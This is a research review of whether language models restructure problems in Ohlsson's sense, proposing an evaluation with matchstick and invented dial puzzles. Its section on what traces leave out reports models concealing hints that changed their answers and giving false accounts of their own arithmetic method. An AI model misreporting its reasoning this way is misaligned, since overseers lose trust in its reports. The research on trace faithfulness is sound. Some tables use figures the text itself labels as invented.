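Larger models seem to benefit from correcting themselves. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided 1,260 traces from five models into small steps and labelled how the steps relate. Where the reasoning models, which included DeepSeek-R1, explicitly corrected an earlier step, about 64% of the original steps were valid, compared with 84% of the replacements. The replacements were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). This suggests that second thoughts in a trace are not merely a sign of instability. But most of these corrections were local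 repairs, such as recalculating a molecular weight, which a solver can make without representing the problem differently.

### Counting restructuring in traces

Li and colleagues looked for restructuring directly in a broader study, first posted in November 2025 and since revised. They listed 28 elements of reasoning from the psychological literature, including "representational restructuring", defined as reformulating a problem for new insight. They used GPT-4.1 to score each element as absent, partly present or present in 192,212 model traces and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud.

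The comparison between people and models uses 30 problems that both attempted. After adjusting for trace length, the restructuring score was 0.74 for models and 0.47 for people. Taken at face value, these scores mean that models restructure more than people do. In both groups, restructuring was somewhat more common in correct traces than in incorrect ones.

There are good reasons not to take this result at face value. The models scored higher than people on 25 of the 28 elements, so a higher score on restructuring doesn't set it apart. Models also tend to write everything out, whereas people thinking aloud leave familiar steps unsaid. And the problems were not designed to mislead. In one, a friend is slow to answer texts but attentive in person, and the solver has to work out what is going on and what to do about it. Someone can solve this by reasoning carefully from a sensible first reading,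 without restructuring the problem.

The label is also very broad. Lee and colleagues say the taxonomy uses the "widest possible definition of restructuring". Their examples include replacing the question of which phone is better with the question of which has more memory, and rewriting a fraction as a sum of simpler ones. Jinu Lee worked on both papers, so the comment comes from someone who knows the taxonomy. Under Ohlsson's narrower definition, neither example would count unless the original version had excluded the solution. Rewriting the fraction is a standard technique, so a student who uses it is recalling a method.

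Li and colleagues also found that models most often started to build a solution before they had worked out what kind of problem they had. In successful traces, both people and models tended to begin by identifying the relevant features and constraints. When the researchers gave models a plan based on successful traces, the strongest models improved by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems, while weaker ones got worse. The stronger models apparently had abilities that they did not use without guidance, which is similar to Ohlsson's claim that a stuck solver is often competent. However, the plan may also have supplied part of the method.

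### Giving the model a new representation

Even if models rarely restructure problems by themselves, giving them a new representation might help. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by rewriting problems in mathematics, logic and programming. Some rewrites spelled out intermediate goals, others presented the task as a different kind of problem, and others removed incidental detail. None was allowed to reveal the answer or change what the problem required.

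In one programming task, GPT-4o-mini was instructed to add a tuple (a fixed sequence of items) to a list. It altered the existing list and failed the test. When the instruction was rewritten as a question about what the list should look like afterwards, the model returned a new list and passed.

Eight models attempted 1,064 problems and solved 56.0% of the originals on average. The average rises to 83.6% if a problem counts as solved when a model succeeds on the original or any rewrite. The second figure is an upper bound, because choosing the best version of each problem requires knowing which answers are correct.

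Trying more versions of a problem also gives a model more chances to succeed by luck. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, which solved 43.7% of the original problems in one attempt. Six attempts at the original raised this to 54.8%, and the original plus five ordinary paraphrases raised it to 60.3%. A fixed set of the structured rewrites reached 76.0%. Luck therefore explains some of the gain but probably not most of it, at least for this older model.

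Choosing a suitable rewrite in advance was much harder. On new problems, a rule based on the type of problem raised average accuracy from 61.7% to 63.8%. When GPT-4o chose rewrites without the rule, accuracy fell to 60.0%. A poorly chosen representation can therefore lower accuracy. In one case, the rewrite turned a question about how an ordinary person would judge the cause of an event into a question about policy, and the model no longer answered it correctly.

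These results support the part of Ohlsson's theory that says a solver can have the knowledge to solve a problem and still fail because of how the problem is presented. Similarly, people solved the candle problem more often when the key objects were underlined. But the study's software supplied the new representation, so the results don't show that the solver could have produced it. The rewrites also didn't target the hidden assumptions that make insight problems hard. Spelling out the goals of the nine-dot problem, for example, would still leave the solver drawing inside the square.

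### What a trace leaves out

All the studies of traces assume that the text reflects how the model reached its answer, but there is good evidence that it often leaves things out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A model could likewise take a reframing from a puzzle's wording and write a trace in which the idea seems to be its own.

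A model may also describe a method it did not use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It gave this explanation after the fact, not in a reasoning trace, but the example shows that a model's fluent account of its own work can be wrong.

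The text of a trace can affect the model's final answer, though. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others, so an evaluator can't assume that traces from different kinds of problems are equally informative.

Lee and colleagues compared the text of reasoning traces with the network's computation more closely by hiding one step of a trace from the model and measuring how much its predictions for a later step changed. If the text reflected the computation, hiding a step should mainly affect the later steps that build on it. In traces from QwQ-32B, the measured effects were hardly better at identifying those steps than guessing that each step depends on the ones just before it. The text may misrepresent the computation, or the technique may be too crude, since nearby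 text affects a model's predictions whatever its logical role.

Siddharth Boppana and colleagues' *Reasoning Theater* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It used probes, simple programs trained to read a model's likely answer from the activity inside its network. According to Kou and colleagues' summary, turning points in the text occur where the probes register a change, so a written change of mind may often correspond to a real one. But such a probe detects a new answer, which a model can reach by correcting a sum as well as by restructuring the problem.

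### Representations that change within a context

To find restructuring inside a network, researchers need to look at how it encodes the problem as well as which answer it favours. Each layer turns every token of the text into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. This is not the same as a problem representation in Ohlsson's sense, which includes the goal and the permitted moves. But if a model starts to treat a box as a shelf, the numbers for "box" should change too.

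Such changes can happen without further training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2024), Core Francisco Park and colleagues placed familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid that the model was not shown. They made a list of words by moving at random between neighbouring squares, then gave the model the list and had it predict which word could come next. When the list was short, the model's internal representations reflected the words' ordinary meanings. As the list grew, they reorganised quite suddenly, so that neighbouring words on the grid had similar representations.

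Familiar associations could hinder this change. When the days of the week appeared in a new order, the network represented the new arrangement, but the usual order remained the stronger pattern. This resembles how past experience keeps an unhelpful representation in place.

The experiment shows that a model can re-encode familiar things while it reads, even though its network is fixed. It does not show restructuring of the kind Ohlsson described, because the prompt supplied the new arrangement through many examples, whereas the solver of an insight problem has only the puzzle and some failed attempts. Hanna and Mueller studied small models that kept two readings of a misleading sentence active at once, which suggests one way a change could begin. Neither study shows a model using such a change to solve a problem it had previously failed.

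### Sudden switches in simple networks

Simple networks can change strategy suddenly even when they learn only in small steps, as Anika Löwe and colleagues showed in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (2024). People watched clouds of coloured dots and learned by trial and error which response went with which direction of movement. The movement was often hard to see. Partway through, the colour of the dots also began to predict the right response, but nobody told the participants. Only some noticed, and their performance then improved abruptly.

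The researchers trained very simple networks on a version of the same task. Each network had one input for movement and one for colour, each with a gate that controlled how much that input affected the response. The training method pushed the gates towards closing unless they proved useful, and added random noise to each update. As with the people, only some networks started to use colour, and they did so suddenly after a delay.

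The switch had a gradual cause. While the colour gate was nearly closed, the network slowly learned what the colours meant, with little effect on its responses. Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge". Once noise had opened the gate far enough for colour to improve performance, the gate opened quickly. Networks without the gates and the noise did not behave this way.

This is close to Ohlsson's 2011 account, in which small, hidden changes eventually let a weaker interpretation overtake the dominant one. It also shows that sudden improvement doesn't require a special mechanism for insight. But the networks learned the colour rule during the task, from feedback on many trials, whereas a person at an unwarranted impasse already has the knowledge needed to solve the problem. The switch also depended on changes to the networks' connections. A language model's connections normally stay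 fixed while it works on a puzzle, so it could not switch this way then, though it could during training.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues traced the hidden progress in detail in a somewhat larger network, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models). It was learning to add numbers on a clock-like scale, where the count returns to zero after a fixed point. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rose sharply. By examining the network, the researchers found that it had been building a general method well before the rise, while the memorised answers still dominated its output. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have dated the change too late and thought it more abrupt than it was.

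## What an evaluation built on the theory would need

The evaluator of a leading model usually sees only its text and its answers, not the network, and so has to infer restructuring from behaviour, with an argument like this:

1. The model's first representation of the problem excluded the solution.
2. Neither the solution nor the reframing that leads to it came from the model's training or from the prompt.
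3. Search within the first representation could not have reached the solution.
4. The model solved the problem.
5. Therefore the model restructured the problem by itself.

If a solver's representation doesn't allow a solution and the solver works it out anyway, the representation must have changed. With the premise about training, it also follows that the model found the new representation instead of remembering it. The hard part is showing that the premises are true. Researchers have used most of the measurements below separately, but no published evaluation appears to combine them, so the test described here is a proposal.

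| Premise | Measurement that would support it | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The first representation excluded the solution | The decisive kind of option is missing from thousands of first proposals and from the model's own list of permitted moves | The model may consider options that it never writes down |
| Neither the answer nor the reframing came from training or the prompt | The puzzle belongs to an invented domain and turns on an assumption that no known puzzle uses | Nobody can search for a trick in every possible wording |
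| Search could not have reached the solution | With few attempts and no tools, the model succeeds far more often than its first proposals predict | The model may work through a wide set of options in order and reach the decisive one late |
| The model solved the problem | A program checks the answer, and the puzzle has no other solution | The change of approach may not have caused the success |

The premise about search is needed even though nobody can find a solution in a space that excludes it. An evaluator can observe only that the model has not proposed the solution so far, not that its representation excludes it. A solver may also need a new representation even when the old one contains the answer. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) compares the effort of continuing to search with familiar concepts against the effort of looking for new ones. On its account, a problem can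 be solvable in principle under the old representation but out of reach for a solver with limited resources. The mutilated checkerboard is an example. The evaluator therefore has to set a search budget and claim only that search would not have reached the solution within it.

To check whether the change caused the success, the evaluator can copy a run just before and just after the first proposal of the decisive kind, then continue each copy 50 times, which is impossible with people. If continuations from the second copy succeed much more often than those from the first, the proposal contributed to the success.

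### How a list can replace insight

Familiar insight puzzles need very little search. The Type C problem III = III + III has 13 sticks. Suppose the result must still be an equation with three numerals and two signs. Moving one stick can then produce only ten readable equations:

- Six come from moving a stick from one numeral to another, as in II = IIII + III.
- Three come from taking the upright stick out of the plus sign and adding it to a numeral, as in IIII = III − III.
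- One comes from turning that upright stick on its side, which gives III = III = III.

Of the ten possible equations, only III = III = III is true. The other nine write four as IIII, so a solver who accepts only the standard IV is left with just the answer. Many students failed to solve this problem, but a model could solve it by writing out all ten equations in a few lines and checking the sums, without ever having expected an equation to be a calculation.

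The number of solutions to III = III + III depends on the rules. If a solver may split a numeral, laying the middle stick of the last III flat gives III = III + I − I, an ordinary equation that is true. The same move on the III just after the equals sign gives III = I − I + III. Moving a stick from the first III to lie across the equals sign gives II ≠ III + III, which is also true. Knoblich and colleagues give each problem a unique solution, but this one has a unique solution only if the result keeps its original form. A model could answer III = III + I − I without relaxing the constraint that the puzzle is supposed to test, and a marking program with a single stored answer would count it as a failure.

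An evaluator should therefore have a program list every legal move before using a puzzle. Ji and colleagues' program explored all legal moves of one or two sticks in their digit puzzles and found 1.4 million puzzles with at least one solution, of which 57% had more than one. But such a program can also solve the puzzles, so a model that can run code can write a similar one and skip the thinking that the test is meant to measure.

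The model must work without code, and each puzzle must have far more options than the model can try. Each verdict should be based on a single run, because a system that restarts a hundred times is searching on a larger scale.

### Finding the model's own assumptions

A model may not get stuck where people do, so its own first attempts are a better guide to its assumptions than studies of people. The evaluator can run the model thousands of times on each puzzle, keep only the first option it proposes in each run, and sort these options by what they change. In matchstick arithmetic, for instance, the categories might be whether a numeral changes, whether an operator changes and how many equals signs remain. A kind of move that the rules allow but the model never proposes may point to a hidden assumption. To check, the evaluator can ask the model in separate runs to list every kind of move the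 rules permit. If the missing kind is on that list, the model's representation included it and the model only ranked it low. The request might change how the model represents the rules, so it should not come in the same run as the puzzle.

A few hundred runs are too few to rule out that a model could often reach the answer without changing its representation. If none of 200 first proposals is decisive, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, a model that makes 50 proposals in a full run and never changes its representation has a 1 − 0.985⁵⁰, or about 53%, chance of making at least one decisive proposal. It takes about 3,000 first proposals, none of them decisive, to bring this figure below 5%.

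This procedure gives each model its own test, because two models may make different assumptions. That makes it harder to rank models. An evaluator could use a common pool of puzzles and report how each model did on the ones that misled it in its first attempts.

The order of difficulty that Ohlsson's theory predicts is not specific to insight, so an evaluation would need more than the simpler test of whether a model finds puzzles hard in that order. Thevenot and Oakhill (2008), in *A generalization of the representational change theory from insight to non-insight problems*, studied ordinary arithmetic word problems, which people solve step by step. People found alternative representations easier to construct and maintain when this meant breaking a narrow constraint rather than a wide one. A model with the same order of difficulty might resemble people in how it handles constraints generally,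 without having had to restructure anything.

### Matched puzzles in an invented domain

An invented domain is the best protection against recall, and it also lets the evaluator control how much work each puzzle takes. One puzzle could use a panel with three dials and a plate. Each of the four parts has the numbers 0 to 5 spaced evenly around its edge and shows one of them in a window. A turn moves any one part to the next number around its edge. The goal is to make all four parts show the same number in two turns.

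| Item | Plate shows | Dials show | Solution | Assumption to drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 1, 3, 3 | Turn the first dial twice | None |
| Past five | 0 | 4, 0, 0 | Turn the first dial twice, from 4 to 5 to 0 | A dial stops at its highest number |
| Plate | 1 | 3, 3, 3 | Turn the plate twice | The plate sets a fixed target |

Each puzzle has only one solution, in which the solver turns one part twice. The wording and the amount of arithmetic are the same. If the model solves the plain item but not the plate item, the extra difficulty probably comes from the assumption.

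As it stands, the panel is too easy. Two turns on four parts allow only ten combinations, no more than the matchstick puzzle does. The idea that a dial can pass its highest number is also familiar from clocks and combination locks. A panel with 12 parts and six turns would have 12,376 combinations, too many to write out in a short answer, but it would still need less familiar assumptions. A strong model might also see at once that the plate can turn. Its first proposals would show this, and the evaluator would discard the item for that model.

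Published tests often fail to match their items this closely. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tests whether models can design finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. Models succeeded when a rule concerned the third-last symbol, but failed when it concerned the fourth-last and there was an additional rule about the order of symbols. The paper takes this as a sign that the earlier successes came from retrieving patterns. But a machine that checks the third-last symbol of a string of a's and b's needs 8 states, and one that checks the fourth-last needs 16, even before the additional rule. The new problem was both less familiar and longer, and either difference could explain the failure.

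Unfamiliar content can lower accuracy by itself. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs questions about factual documents with questions about invented ones that have the same structure and require the same reasoning. Accuracy was up to 15.7% lower on the invented documents, although the models rarely gave the factual answer by mistake. Both problems in a matched pair should therefore be invented. Comparing a new plate puzzle with a published puzzle would mix the effect of the assumption with that of novelty. The instructions must also stay the same. Zhang and colleagues kept one prompt throughout when they rewrote problems for eight models.

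An invented domain also makes the theory harder to apply, because Ohlsson traces misleading assumptions to past experience and nobody has past experience of this panel. The puzzle can mislead only if it borrows a familiar assumption, such as that a target stays fixed, or if the evaluator first gives the model a series of plain items to build up a habit. Borrowed assumptions are closer to what Ohlsson had in mind, but the more familiar an assumption is, the more likely someone has written about dropping it. Habits built up within the conversation avoid that problem but are shallower, and a model that overcomes one may still fail to overcome an assumption that runs through its whole training corpus.

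### Carrying a change over to the next puzzle

Ohlsson's theory predicts that dropped assumptions stay dropped, so a solver who has turned the plate once should think of turning it next time, even if the next puzzle looks different. A model's weights do not change between problems, so a test of transfer has to put both puzzles in the same context.

The second puzzle can look like the first or not, and it can require dropping the same assumption or a different one, which gives four conditions. The evaluator might change the look but keep the structure by replacing the panel with a row of garden sundials. If the model has a new representation, it should do better whenever the assumption is the same, even if the puzzle looks different. If it is copying its earlier text, it should do better whenever the puzzle looks the same. It may also turn the plate for no reason on a plain item.

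The second matchstick experiment covered only half of this design, since every group needed the same changes of representation. Nasvytis and Fan tested the other half by comparing people whose five puzzles all needed the same kind of move with people whose puzzles each needed a different kind. Unlike the students in the earlier experiment, their participants learned only whether each answer was right and were not shown solutions to the puzzles they missed. Accuracy in the first group rose from an estimated 32% on the first puzzle to 75% on the fifth, while in the second group it stayed between 32% and 39%. After their first success, people in the first group solved 84% of the remaining puzzles, against 44% in the second. An evaluator could give a model the same feedback, using new puzzles and varying how they look.

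Transfer shows that a model has a usable representation, but not where the representation came from. In *CORE*, Nasvytis, Han and colleagues (2026) had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, solve matchstick puzzles with its weights fixed. Whenever the model failed, their software showed it the failed attempt beside a correct attempt at a similar puzzle and prompted it to explain the difference. The software kept a lesson the model suggested if the model then solved the failed puzzle with that lesson in its context. Later, the software added the most useful lessons to the prompts for new puzzles.

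The model solved 68% of new puzzles without lessons and 91% with lessons from ten practice puzzles. Adding whole earlier attempts to the prompt did not help, as the model then solved 63%. One lesson the model wrote was to turn a minus sign into a second equals sign, so that three equal terms make a true statement, which is the reframing that Type C problems require.

These results make it plausible that a short statement of a reframing can carry over within a context, but they are weak evidence that the model restructured anything. The method needs a correct attempt at a similar puzzle before it can draw a lesson, so some run had already found a related solution, perhaps by luck. The model may also have known about second equals signs from its training. The published scores don't separate types of puzzle, so the improvement may have come mostly from better checking. The method would be more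 informative on an invented panel, with a record of which run first turned the plate and what it had tried before.

### Hints that help one kind of item

If a particular assumption blocks the model on some items, a hint about that assumption should help on those items and hardly at all on others. The matchstick researchers ran a version of this test in their third experiment, using puzzles that already contained two equals signs. This made Type C puzzles easy but left Type D puzzles hard.

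On the panel, one hint might be that every part can turn, including the plate, and another might be that no part has a stop. The first should raise scores on plate items, and the second on past-five items. A third group of runs should get general advice to question assumptions. If the general advice helps as much as the specific hints, the model may only have needed to work more carefully. If a specific hint helps on every item, including the plain ones, it has probably done something other than remove an assumption.

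A model that fails even with the right hint may lack some knowledge or be unable to finish the search, so its failure without the hint is not evidence of fixation. *Beyond Memorization* gives hints in three stages to see whether models can correct themselves. A panel test could also use three stages, telling the model first that its answer is wrong, then that an assumption is wrong, and finally which assumption it is. A model that recovers at an earlier stage has made more of the change itself.

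Hints can also teach a model to look for a trick in every problem. To guard against this, some items after the hint about the plate should look like plate items but need only a dial. A model that has understood the panel will leave the plate alone on these items. They follow the example of the altered riddles of Fascendini and colleagues, which look like riddles but need a plain answer.

### A worked example

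All the numbers in this table are invented. They are for a case where the model makes 40 proposals per run, without tools, and the evaluator has already collected 3,000 first proposals on the items with an assumption to drop.

| Pattern | Published puzzles solved | New plain items solved | New items with an assumption to drop solved | Same items solved with the right hint | First proposals of the decisive kind |
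|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the answer | 95% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Search | 80% | 80% | 78% | 80% | 25% |
| Restructuring | 80% | 80% | 35% | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed | 90% | 80% | 33% | 78% | 1% |

A model that only recalls answers does well on published puzzles but fails on all new items, including the plain ones. A model that searches proposes the kind of option that solves the puzzle from the start, so the assumption that was supposed to block it makes no difference.

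The restructuring pattern combines three findings: items with an assumption are much harder than plain ones that take the same work, the right hint removes the difference, and the decisive option never appears among the first proposals. With none in 3,000 first proposals, the option's true rate is at most about 0.1%. If that rate stayed the same throughout a run, 40 proposals would include a decisive option in no more than about 4% of runs. The model succeeds in 35% of runs, so its proposals must have changed as it worked.

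The mixed pattern looks almost the same, but 1% of first proposals are decisive. Forty independent proposals at that rate would include at least one decisive proposal in 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ of runs, or 33%, which matches the model's score. Search can fully explain this result if turning the plate was always a possible but unlikely proposal. Restructuring can also explain it if a few runs began with a better representation and most of the others changed theirs later. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but the order of proposals might. Under search, a decisive proposal is as likely on the fifth attempt as on the thirty-fifth. Under restructuring, decisive proposals should be absent at first and then become common, and the model should keep making them even after one fails.

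This last comparison assumes that the model searches at random. A methodical solver that tries all the dials before the plate would also leave the plate out for a long time and then succeed. Its own list of permitted moves, collected in separate runs, should include the plate, which would identify it as methodical.

Real results can be just as ambiguous. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026) tests models on *xiehouyu*, Chinese sayings whose first half works like a riddle and whose second half gives the answer, often through a pun. It compares accuracy on little-known existing sayings with accuracy on newly written ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than people on the new sayings and almost equally well on both kinds, which suggests it can work such riddles out. But the accuracy gap between old and new sayings gives only a lower bound on memorisation, as the paper points out, because a model that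 has memorised the old sayings and can also reason will show no gap.

A stored reframing has no row in the table because it has no pattern of its own. A model might remember the trick at once, which looks like search, or only after several failures, which looks like restructuring. The evaluator can make recall a less likely explanation by using many unrelated assumptions. A model might have read about one of them, but it is much less likely to have read about 30 that the evaluator invented separately. A single habit learned in training, such as checking which objects the rules leave free to move, could still help with several at once, but under the working definitions given earlier, a habit that general would not count as a stored trick.

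The number of different puzzles matters more than the number of runs. With 100 puzzles of each kind, a score of 35% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from 78%. A thousand runs on one puzzle would measure performance on that puzzle precisely but give little evidence of how the model does on others.

### What a verdict would be for

Developers already make decisions that depend on whether a model can go beyond known methods. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's safety tests of the model, has separate thresholds for help with making known chemical or biological weapons and help with creating novel ones. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached the first threshold but not the second, because the model's weaknesses limited its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

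Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, in the same way. MCNAIR reviews the public evidence for that judgement and finds that most of it comes from exercises in which people tried to get useful help from the model. The model fell short in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. These are much broader than an inability to restructure. A test built on Ohlsson's theory could at most add evidence about one of these failings, by showing on harmless puzzles whether a model can get past an assumption that its training favours.

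The test would be irrelevant for known weapons, because the danger there is that a model retrieves existing methods and explains them well. A model that never restructures could still help someone develop a novel weapon. A long search could find a dangerous new combination of known methods, or a skilled user could supply the reframing.

The main argument for caring only about success is that a harmful design does the same damage however the model arrived at it. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, took a similar approach when it examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It relied mainly on the model's performance on long, difficult tasks. Deployed models also have tools, many attempts and other agents to work with. The proposed test would forbid all of these, so its results could badly understate what the whole system can do.

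Tests cover few of the problems a model will meet, which is the argument for examining how it reaches its answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends doing so because memorisation and plain comprehension can also produce correct answers. If two models both score 80% and one relies on stored reframings, their scores may differ on problems that need a reframing nobody has written down.

Evaluators could test whether this happens. They would choose models with similar scores on ordinary tasks but different verdicts on the panel, then give them new problems from unrelated fields, each with a different misleading assumption. Collecting thousands of first proposals would be worth the considerable effort if the verdicts improved on ordinary scores in predicting which models succeed, but there would be little reason to do it otherwise.

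When evaluators can write new problems of the kind that worries them and check the answers, measuring success on those problems is simpler and more convincing than inferring how the model solves them. Evaluators can't responsibly check answers about novel weapons, because that would mean building and testing the weapons. For such weapons, evidence that a model repeatedly gets past unfamiliar assumptions would be a reason for more caution. But a model should not get a lower risk rating because it showed no restructuring on the panel, where it had only 40 proposals and no tools.
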